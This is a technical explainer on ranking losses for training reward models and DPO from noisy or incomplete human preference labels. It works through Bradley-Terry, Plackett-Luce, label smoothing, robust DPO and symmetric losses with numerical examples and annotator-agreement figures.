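# Ranking losses for noisy and incomplete human preference labels

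## What are ranking losses, and how do preference labels go wrong?

A ranking loss is a number that measures how poorly a model's scores match a recorded order of preference. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number, which raises the scores of items people ranked high and lowers the scores of items they ranked low. Search engines use ranking losses to order documents by relevance. Developers of language models use them to teach a model which responses people prefer, after it has learned to predict text.

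Some developers train a reward model, a network usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for the quality of the response. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce responses with higher scores. Others train the language model directly on the preferences, often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Both approaches use the same few formulas, and mistakes in the labels can affect both.

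Developers collect comparisons because people are bad at giving consistent ratings. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average ratings of aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When annotators compared pairs instead, their rankings came closer to the group's. Comparison removes the problem of personal rating habits, but many other problems remain.

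### One prompt and four responses

Suppose a prompt asks a language model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model writes four responses. Response A is accurate and simple, B is accurate but long-winded, C is vague, and D claims that the sky reflects the sea. These responses form a candidate set, which is the set of K responses to one prompt that an annotator compares. Here K = 4, and the correct order from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

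An annotator could record this order in full, which determines the preference in all six pairs. She could pick only the best response, A, which determines the preference in three pairs and leaves the order of B, C and D unknown. She could compare only B with C and record that B is better. She could also label A and B equally good, or skip the prompt and leave no label.

All of these occur in practice. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but dropped them before training, and they told labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four responses, so that each reading of a prompt served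 more responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's stored memories of them, participants compared two responses using five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

### Three cross-entropy losses

A model gives each response a number, called its score, and ranks the responses by score. For a pair, the margin m is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the one labelled worse, so the model's order matches the label when m is positive. Suppose a partly trained model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1.

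To turn scores into a loss, one needs a rule for how likely each label is. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual rule in 1952, and chess ratings rest on an equivalent formula. Writing s(A) for the score of A, the Bradley-Terry model states:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The last expression is the logistic function, σ(m). With scores of 2 and 1, the margin is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the model as an approximation of human preferences that often works well.

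Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. For one pair this gives pairwise cross-entropy, which many papers call the logistic or Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

At a margin of 1 the loss is 0.313 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). At a margin of 3, as between A and D, it falls to 0.049. If the annotator had recorded that B beats A, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.313. To apply this loss to a full ranking, the InstructGPT researchers averaged it over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs from the prompt. The six margins in the example are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the average loss is 0.207.

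If the annotator has only picked a favourite, the natural choice is top-choice cross-entropy. It compares the exponential of the favourite's score with the total for the whole set:

loss = −log [exp(s(best)) / Σ exp(s(j))], with the sum over all K candidates

Here the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. A's share is 0.644, so the loss is 0.440. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models with this loss, though their printed formula lacks the minus sign.

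The Plackett-Luce loss extends the idea to a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all K candidates, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on until one is left. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of the choices, so the loss is a sum:

loss = −Σ log [exp(s(k)) / (exp(s(k)) + exp(s(k+1)) + … + exp(s(K)))], for k = 1 to K − 1

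where s(k) is the score of the response that the annotator put in place k. In the example, the probability of choosing A from four is 0.644, of choosing B from the remaining three 0.665, and of choosing C over D 0.731. The product is 0.313, and the loss is 0.440 + 0.408 + 0.313 = 1.161. The first term is exactly the top-choice cross-entropy. That the total is much larger than the 0.207 above does not mean that the model fits the ranking worse under Plackett-Luce, since one figure adds up three choices and the other averages six pairs.

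With only two candidates, A and B, there is one choice to make, so the sum reduces to the single term −log [exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))]. This equals log(1 + exp(−m)), or 0.313 again. The Plackett-Luce loss is therefore the same as the pairwise loss when K = 2 and differs from it only when K is 3 or more.

### What DPO changes

DPO keeps these losses and replaces the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the score of a response y to a prompt x as

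s(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the language model in training assigns to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference model (normally the same language model before preference training), and β is a positive constant. A response scores above zero if training has made it more likely than it was.

The formula comes from the goal of the older method, reinforcement learning, which is to find a language model that earns high reward without drifting far from the reference model. β sets how heavily drift is penalized. For any reward r, the best such model gives each response a probability of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the score above plus β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) takes far too much computation because it sums over every possible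 response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin between two responses to the same prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that it also cancels at every step of the Plackett-Luce product.

Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO training has moved the log-probability of A from −45 to −40 and that of B from −47 to −52. A then scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5, so the margin is 1 and the loss is again 0.313. Because the loss is the same function of the margin, results about that function carry over from reward models to DPO. An error can still have different consequences, because in DPO changing the score changes what the language model writes.

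### How labels go wrong

The simplest labeling error is a random reversal. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each pair of responses has a correct label, and that the dataset contains the opposite label with a fixed probability ε, the error rate, which is below one half. Because ε does not depend on the prompt, the responses or which response is better, the mathematics is easy but the model is somewhat unrealistic.

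Random reversal is also hard to apply to rankings, as Wu and colleagues note. If only the pair A and C is reversed in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is not a ranking. Faults in a ranking therefore have to move whole responses. Wu and colleagues test two kinds of artificial fault. One swaps the two neighbours whose quality marks are closest, and the other promotes a lower-ranked response to first place.

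Kendall's τ quantifies the difference in severity. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Swapping B and C reverses one of the six pairs and gives a τ of 0.67 with the correct ranking. Moving D to the top reverses three and gives a τ of 0. This move also corrupts the first choice in the Plackett-Luce series, which is made from the full set. An annotator could produce such a label by misreading the scale or believing a fluent but false response, though Wu and colleagues do not measure how often that happens.

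One would expect honest annotators to make the most mistakes on near-ties, and Ziegler and colleagues observed that pairs of similar responses have no clear correct answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a small, direct test. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Where they had first called one response "much better", they chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). Where they had said "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected by chance. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so its direction is plausible but its size is very uncertain.

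Errors from one-sided bias all lean the same way. An annotator may favour the longer response, or the one on the left of the screen. The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. If so, collecting more labels from the same people would have reinforced the model's copying, whereas random reversals average out over many labels. Measurements of bias in individual annotators are harder to find. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of comparisons that went to item A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators, and the share of ties from 0% to 25.7%. This suggests personal leanings, but item A may have been the better one more often.

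Finally, labels go missing, and rarely at random. A labeler who skips unclear prompts removes hard cases, and a researcher who drops ties removes close ones. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 972 judgments, excluding repeats. Quality checks removed 151, and 148 of the remaining 821 were ties. Because the "slightly better" answers had proved so unstable, the researchers kept only the clear preferences for their reward model, which left 291 pairs, or 30% of the judgments collected. A language model had already narrowed each participant's 100 pairs to the 15 with the most substantial differences. Writing a likelihood for ties and partial rankings is a separate problem from handling wrong labels, but the same dataset usually has both problems.

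### Error and honest disagreement

A label that favours the worse response is not always an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A has a margin of 1 over B, B still wins 27% of comparisons even when no annotator makes a mistake, for example because some readers prefer a longer explanation. These labels make it possible to estimate the margin as 1 rather than 10. If A won every comparison, pairwise cross-entropy would keep falling however large the margin became.

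Errors come on top of this. If a fraction ε of labels flips after people have formed their preferences, the share of recorded labels that favour A is

(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε (1 − σ(m))

With a true margin of 1 and an ε of 10%, the share of labels favouring the better response is 68.5% instead of 73.1%. A margin of 0.78 with no errors produces the same 68.5%, so labels on a single pair can't distinguish the two cases, however many people label it. The difference shows up when responses are far apart in quality. At a margin of 6, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a labeller prefers the worse response at about 0.25%, so if 10% of labels still favour it, the honest disagreement that the model describes cannot explain them.

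There is some evidence of both. When choosing among four responses, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, even though they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The disagreement among the researchers suggests real ambiguity, and their lower agreement with the labelers suggests that the labelers were also doing something the researchers had not intended.

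### What annotator agreement reveals about ε

Since nobody has the correct labels, researchers usually measure how often two annotators agree. Liang and colleagues (2024) reported agreement of 57–76% on a single dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The agreement range covers human annotators, the dataset's own labels and two language models, so it doesn't measure human agreement alone. They inferred from this range that roughly 25–45% of labels are noise.

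That inference counts all disagreement as error, which is too much. Suppose two annotators each err independently at rate ε. They agree if both are right, with probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, with probability ε². Adding these gives

agreement = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

and, solving for the error rate, ε = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2. An agreement of 72% implies an ε of about 17%, not 28%. The reason is simple enough: it takes only one mistaken annotator out of two to cause a disagreement. On the same assumptions, the range of 57–76% implies error rates of 14–31%.

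Newer figures mostly fall within the old range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports human agreement near 80% on 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed.

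| Source | Who is compared | Agreement | ε if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 16% |
| the same | labelers who produced none of it | 77.3% | 13% |
| Liang and colleagues | humans, dataset labels and language models | 57–76% | 14–31% |
| *TaP* | humans, ties allowed | nearly 80% | no simple conversion |
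| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | experts | 71.4% | 17% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | the same people, three days apart | 68.0% | 20% |

The last row rests on 75 repeated judgments, so its standard error is about 5 points. It is still useful because differences in taste between people can't explain it. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, exactly two on 52.54%, and none on 8.29%. An average pair of annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, but this is not directly comparable with the figures in the table because chance agreement is 25% with four labels and 50% with two.

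Confusing agreement between experts with accuracy can lead us to underestimate how well a model can do. The study that compared research reports treats the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. Yet if each expert errs 17% of the time, a model that always picked the correct report would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. Even when neither report is correct, a model can match an expert at least as often as two experts match each other. If a fraction p of experts prefers one report, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a model that always sides with the majority matches a single expert at least that often.

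The 17% may not be the true error rate either. Agreement would also be 72% if annotators never disagreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%, in which case most of the "errors" would be on pairs with no correct answer. Shared bias can instead make the formula underestimate ε, because two annotators who both favour long responses will agree with each other even when both are wrong. This matters for labels from language models, which agreed with each other more than 90% of the time in *TaP*, well above the human figure. The models may be more careful than people, or they may have picked up the same preferences from similar training data, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

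## What does a wrong label do to cross-entropy, and can the loss be corrected?

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the harm that a wrong label does depends on the size of its gradient. For pairwise cross-entropy, ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), the derivative with respect to the margin is

dℓ/dm = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m)

The minus sign means that a training step raises the margin, and the weight σ(−m) sets how strongly. This weight is also the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, so labels that contradict the model's scores have much more effect than labels that fit them.

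Suppose a model scores response A, the accurate explanation of the blue sky, four points above D, which claims that the sky reflects the sea. If the label favours A, its weight is σ(−4) = 0.018. If an annotator mistakenly favours D, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.982, close to the maximum of 1, so the wrong label has as much weight as about 55 correct ones. Early in training, when the model's scores are poor, it makes sense to learn most from the labels that contradict them, but later in training a growing share of those labels are wrong.

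DPO applies the same weight to an update that makes the response labelled better more likely and the other less likely, so a reversed label trains the language model to write the worse response. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the weight of a flipped pair tends to 1 as the score of the response wrongly labelled worse grows.

Further training doesn't reduce how much a reversed label changes the gradient. A correct label pushes the margin m up with a gradient of size σ(−m), and a reversed one pushes it down with a gradient of size σ(m), so a reversal changes the gradient by σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1 at every margin. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which deals with deliberate reversals, bases its defences on this property. It works with log-linear models, in which a response's score depends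 on a weighted sum of fixed features, so the shift in the gradient doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

### What the model learns from unlimited labels

More data averages out the randomness of reversals but leaves a bias. If the true margin is m* and a fraction ε of honest Bradley-Terry labels flips, the share of recorded labels that favours the better response, given earlier, simplifies to

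q = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m*)

For a single pair, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability equals this share, q, because the upward and downward pushes on the margin then balance. The model therefore learns a margin of log[q / (1 − q)].

Suppose ε = 0.2 and three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. For each gap of 2, the honest share of 0.881 becomes a recorded share of 0.728, which corresponds to a margin of 0.99. For the gap of 4, the honest share of 0.982 becomes 0.789, which corresponds to a margin of 1.32. The gap of 2 therefore keeps 49% of its size and the gap of 4 keeps 33%, while very small gaps keep 1 − 2ε, or 60%. The margin cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however large the true gap is.

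Every gap keeps its sign, as it does for any ε below one half. But the two smaller gaps add up to 1.97, while the large gap would have to be 1.32, so no single set of scores fits all three pairs. If all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when both small gaps are 0.79 and the large one is 1.58.

Even when the reward model ranks responses correctly, smaller reward differences make the penalty for drifting from the reference model relatively stronger in reinforcement learning. A developer could lower the penalty coefficient β to compensate if all the differences shrank by the same factor, but here they shrink most where the difference in quality is clearest.

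### When the ranking itself changes

If annotators compare every pair in a candidate set equally often, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly despite wrong labels. Setting the gradient for a response's score to zero shows that its predicted win rates against all candidates must have the same sum as its recorded win rates. To keep these sums comparable across responses, count each response as winning half the time against itself. A truly better response has a higher recorded win rate against every opponent, so its sum is higher. Since the predicted sum increases with the response's score, its score must also be higher. A full ranking of K responses meets the condition because it supplies every pair once.

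When some pairs are compared more often than others, the model can learn the wrong order, but only if there are at least four responses. Let A, B, C and D have true scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and let ε be 0.2 again. Annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The model learns that A is 1.36 above D, while B is 0.99 above C and C is 0.99 above D. This puts B 1.97 above D, and therefore above A, even though A has the higher true score. Direct comparisons of A with B reduce the error, but the order stays wrong until they are about 27% as common as comparisons of each of the other three pairs.

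A reward model can make the same mistake across prompts because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose that accuracy is worth 5 points and each of two steps in politeness is worth 2. If the training pairs differ either in accuracy or in one step of politeness, the model learns values of 1.36 for accuracy and 0.99 for each step. It fits its training labels perfectly, but it scores an inaccurate, very polite response above an accurate, curt one, by 1.97 to 1.36, although the accurate response is better by 5 to 4. The numbers are invented, but real comparisons are seldom evenly spread.

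This can happen despite a theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The theorem states that a broad class of losses, including pairwise cross-entropy, always recovers the correct ranking if the majority preference on each pair is correct. The proof sketch treats each pair separately, which works if one set of scores can match every pair at once, but with reversed labels and cross-entropy there is usually no such set.

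### Label smoothing

The older of the two standard corrections replaces a hard label with a soft one. Instead of treating the recorded preference as certain, the loss gives it a probability of 1 − ε:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

When the score is DPO's log-probability ratio, this loss is called conservative DPO. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and mention that other researchers trained reward models with the same formula. It soon became a standard option in software. An old edition of *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for an open-source training library, lists it with a smoothing value between 0 and 0.5. A comment in PyTorch code describes this value as encoding "our uncertainty about the labels".

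The smoothed loss is convex in the margin m and its derivative is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so it is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, this margin is log 9, or about 2.20, and training pushes larger margins back down. For a pair with only one label, plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows in that label's favor, so training keeps increasing the margin even if the label is wrong.

It is easier to see what smoothing does by using the identity ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, which holds for pairwise cross-entropy. The smoothed loss becomes

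ℓ(m) + εm

so smoothing adds a constant upward slope, which makes larger margins more costly and reduces every weight by ε. The reversed label in the opening example goes from a weight of 0.982 to 0.882 when ε is 0.1. A correct label on the same pair goes from 0.018 to −0.082, which means that it now pushes the margin down. Smoothing restrains the model on all pairs and has no way of telling the wrong labels from the right ones.

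Smoothing also doesn't remove the bias from reversed labels. On average, smoothing with a value of ε has the same effect as reversing a further random fraction ε of the labels. If 20% are already wrong and the developer smooths by 0.2, the effective error rate is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. True gaps of 2 and 4, which plain cross-entropy learned as 0.99 and 1.32, shrink to 0.56 and 0.72. Smoothing can still help when data are limited, because it keeps a model from fitting each label too closely. But it shrinks the gaps between scores, and with unlimited data this moves them further from their true values.

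### An unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that, averaged over possible reversals, equals the loss on the correct labels. Their method, robust DPO, adapts an older technique for classification with noisy labels:

robust loss L(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

It differs from the smoothed loss in the minus sign and the division. To check that it is unbiased, let m be the margin under the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset contains that label and the loss is L(m). With probability ε it contains the opposite label and the loss is L(−m). The average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε to clear the denominator, is

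(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−m) − ε ℓ(m)]

The two terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m), and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(m). The proof does not depend on the formula for ℓ, so the same construction works for other pairwise losses and for separate reward models. The construction requires the correct ε, which has to be below one half.

For cross-entropy, the identity used above gives a simpler form:

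L(m) = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing adds a slope to the loss, and robust DPO subtracts one. The next table shows the effect, with ε = 0.2, on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 4. A positive weight pushes the model towards the response that the label favours. The last column shows the average push towards the truly better response when 20% of the labels are reversed.

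| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.182 |
| label smoothing | −0.182 | 0.782 | −0.302 |
| robust DPO | 0.351 | 1.315 | 0.018 |

With perfect labels, plain cross-entropy would push by 0.018, and robust DPO matches this exactly. Robust DPO gives the reversed label more weight than plain cross-entropy does, but the correct labels, which outnumber the reversed ones by four to one, also gain enough weight to make up for it.

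### What the correction costs

Because the correction works only on average, individual labels have larger effects. Subtracting the two possible losses for a pair gives

L(m) − L(−m) = [ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss widens the gap between the loss for a correct label and the loss for a reversed one by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at an ε of 0.1, 2.5 at 0.3 and 5 at 0.4. For a pair with a margin of 2 and an ε of 0.3, the plain loss is 0.13 if the label is correct and 2.13 if it is reversed, while the robust loss is −1.37 or 3.63. The expected value of the robust loss is 0.13, the same as the plain loss for the correct label, but its standard deviation is 2.29, about 18 times as large.

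Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε would make it less volatile, but it would also shrink the useful part of the gradient by the same factor, so the only real remedy is more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for log-linear models, the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. By this bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 6.25 times as many at an ε of 0.3 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The proof also assumes that the responses in the dataset cover the feature space well. For neural networks, the bound contains a term that does not vanish however much data there is, so the guarantee is much weaker for the models people train.

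The robust loss also has no lower bound. As the margin grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while the subtracted slope continues forever, so at an ε of 0.3 and a margin of 10 the loss is −7.5. With many labels per pair this does no harm, because the opposing labels pull the margin back. If a share q of the labels favours one response, the loss is lowest where

σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

and with exact shares this is the true margin. But suppose that ten annotators label a pair, nine prefer A, and ε is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 1.17, no probability can be that high, and the best margin is infinite. The same happens whenever q is above 1 − ε or below ε. A pair with only one label always falls outside these limits. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would therefore send the margins to infinity, as it would with plain cross-entropy, but with a push that never fades.

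Another way to find the true margins is to include the reversals in the predicted probability, which makes the loss −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]. Chowdhury and colleagues consider this loss but set it aside, objecting that its average over reversals differs from the clean loss. They are correct, but the loss can still recover the true margins despite that difference. If ε is right and there are enough labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the recorded one, which happens at the true margin on every pair. The loss also stays between zero and −log ε, and in the example from the table, a reversed label has a weight of only 0.05. However, the loss isn't convex, and training will be slow to correct a model that starts out confidently wrong about a pair.

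Robust DPO is harder to extend to rankings. Chowdhury and colleagues give an unbiased version of the Plackett-Luce loss that assumes every wrong ranking is equally likely. It has to subtract the losses of all the other possible rankings (23 for four responses and 362,879 for nine). The assumption is also implausible, since an annotator is far more likely to swap two adjacent responses than to reverse the whole order.

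### The original experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on film reviews. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring positive reviews higher. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. On clean labels, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99. The researchers also trained separate reward models on the noisy labels and used them for reinforcement learning.

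The second test used dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, whose true error rate is unknown. The researchers tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO, got the best results with 0.1, and then used 0.1 for conservative DPO. Other language models judged the responses against the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Loss | Film reviews, DPO: average reward | Film reviews, reinforcement learning: average reward | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large: gain in win rate (%) | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B: gain in win rate (%) |
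|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.78 | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The robust loss performed best in all four columns. Smoothing did worse than no correction in three of them, as one would expect if it only compresses the scores further, but it improved the reward model.

The film-review test suited the robust loss unusually well because the researchers had removed the close pairs and reversed labels at random, at a rate they chose. DPO training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, so margins had little time to grow very large. In the dialogue test, the researchers tuned ε for their own method but not for its rival. The standard deviations they report describe the spread of rewards among generated reviews, so we can't tell from them whether another training run would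 rank the methods in the same order. The models are also very old. In a later test by Nishimori and colleagues on a newer model, neither correction clearly improved on plain DPO, even though robust DPO received the true error rate.

### What happens when ε is wrong

Outside such experiments, a developer has to guess ε. Suppose the true rate is ε and the robust loss uses a different value, a. Putting the recorded share q into the formula for the best margin shows that the model learns as if it had used plain cross-entropy on labels with an error rate of

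(ε − a) / (1 − 2a)

If a is too low, some error remains. With a true rate of 0.2 and a = 0.1, the remaining rate is 0.125. If a is too high, the remaining rate is negative, and the model exaggerates differences instead of understating them. The table gives the learned gap for three true gaps when the true rate is 0.2, with unlimited labels and each pair treated separately.

| Value used in the robust loss | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 4 |
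|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cross-entropy) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | no finite value | no finite value |

Guessing too low is much safer than guessing too high. A guess that is too low still improves on no correction, but one that is too high leaves the loss with no finite optimum on the pairs where people agree most.

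Following the current Hugging Face manual also means guessing low, since it gives 0.1 as a typical value for ε, as recommended in the robust DPO paper. The manual still includes the robust loss but no longer lists conservative DPO as a loss type. The evidence for 0.1 is thin. Chowdhury and colleagues report that it worked best among four values on one dataset, and they chose it by measuring accuracy on held-out labels that presumably contained errors too. A value of 0.1 is below most of the error rates that annotator agreement implies if errors are independent, so it probably leaves some bias in place.

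Even a correct average error rate can be wrong for most pairs. If 10% of labels are wrong overall but only 2% on easy pairs, up to 98% of the labels on an easy pair will agree. This exceeds the 90% limit for an ε of 0.1, so the best margin for that pair is infinite, while hard pairs with error rates above 10% remain undercorrected. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error rate for each pair. A pair with an estimated rate of 0.5 then has no weight, and above 0.5 training favours the response that the label ranked lower.

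## Do bounded losses resist wrong labels without knowing how many there are?

Robust DPO removes the bias from reversed labels only if the developer supplies the right ε. Another family of losses needs no error rate at all. Researchers call a loss symmetric if its values at opposite margins always add up to the same constant C:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = C

Pairwise cross-entropy is not symmetric, because the loss at a margin plus the loss at its negative is not constant. The sum is 1.39 for a margin of 0 and 4.04 for margins of 4 and −4. Nishimori and colleagues studied three symmetric losses. Their method SymPO (symmetric preference optimization) applies one of these losses to DPO's scores.

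| Loss | Formula | C | Bounded | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m)) | 1 | yes | no |
| ramp | 1/2 − m/2, but never below 0 or above 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| unhinged | 1 − m | 2 | no | yes |

The sigmoid loss is the same as the mean absolute error. The model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(m), which falls short of 1 by 1 − σ(m), or σ(−m). Results about mean absolute error in classification therefore apply to preference pairs too, including the proof in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) that this loss tolerates wrong labels.

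### Why the error rate drops out

Take a pair whose margin is m under the correct label. If labels flip with probability ε, the average loss on this pair is (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m). Symmetry allows us to replace ℓ(−m) with C − ℓ(m), which gives

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε [C − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εC

Averaged over all pairs, a symmetric loss on noisy labels equals 1 − 2ε times the loss on correct labels, plus a constant. As long as ε is below one half, the same scores minimize both, so the developer doesn't need to know the value of ε. Robust DPO's correction wouldn't change which scores minimize the loss, because it gives [ℓ(m) − εC] / (1 − 2ε), which is the same loss shifted and rescaled.

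The same result follows from the gradient. A symmetric loss has the same slope at m and −m, so a reversed label pushes exactly as hard as a correct label on the same pair, but in the opposite direction, and the average push follows the more common label. In the last section's example, with a margin of 4 and 20% of labels reversed, the sigmoid loss pushes the margin the right way by 0.011 on average, whereas plain cross-entropy pushed it the wrong way by 0.182.

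Wrong labels still increase the amount of data needed. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the gradient from each label stays the same size. The number of labels needed to make the majority clear therefore grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for robust DPO.

### Biased annotators and difficult pairs

The proof assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. This isn't true if annotators favour the left side of the screen, but the developer can make it true by placing responses at random. Suppose annotators err on 5% of pairs when the left response is better and on 15% when the right one is. With random placement, every pair has a 10% chance of a wrong label, whichever response is better. Swapping the sides doesn't change the loss, because the margin is the difference between the two responses' scores, and neither score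 depends on position.

Nishimori and colleagues go too far in claiming the same for responses in fixed positions, with ε as the average of the two error rates, weighted by how often each side is better. Suppose the left response always comes from GPT-4 and the right one from an older model, and annotators make no mistakes when GPT-4's response is better but err 40% of the time when it is worse. By the formula above, pairs where GPT-4's response is better keep their full weight in the loss, while the others keep only 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 20%. This is harmless if one set of scores can fit every pair. Otherwise, the trained reward model will be biased towards GPT-4's style. The researchers' own example is more extreme, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4. This annotator is wrong on every pair where GPT-4's response is worse, so their theorem, which requires error rates below 50%, doesn't apply.

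The general case, in which each pair has its own error rate, needs further conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on the noisy labels still finds a best model if every rate is below one half and some model has a loss of zero on the correct labels. If the lowest achievable loss is instead ρ, the model trained on noisy labels has a loss on correct labels of at most

ρ / (1 − 2ε_max)

where ε_max is the highest error rate of any pair. The bound holds because each pair's weight lies between 1 − 2ε_max and 1. With a ρ of 0.05 and an ε_max of 0.4, it allows a loss of 0.25. Where annotators are close to guessing, as on near-ties, ε_max approaches one half and the bound becomes useless, although ranking a near-tie wrongly does little harm.

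### What a symmetric loss gives up

The next table compares how strongly one label pushes the margin up under each loss. A negative margin means the label contradicts the model.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise cross-entropy | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
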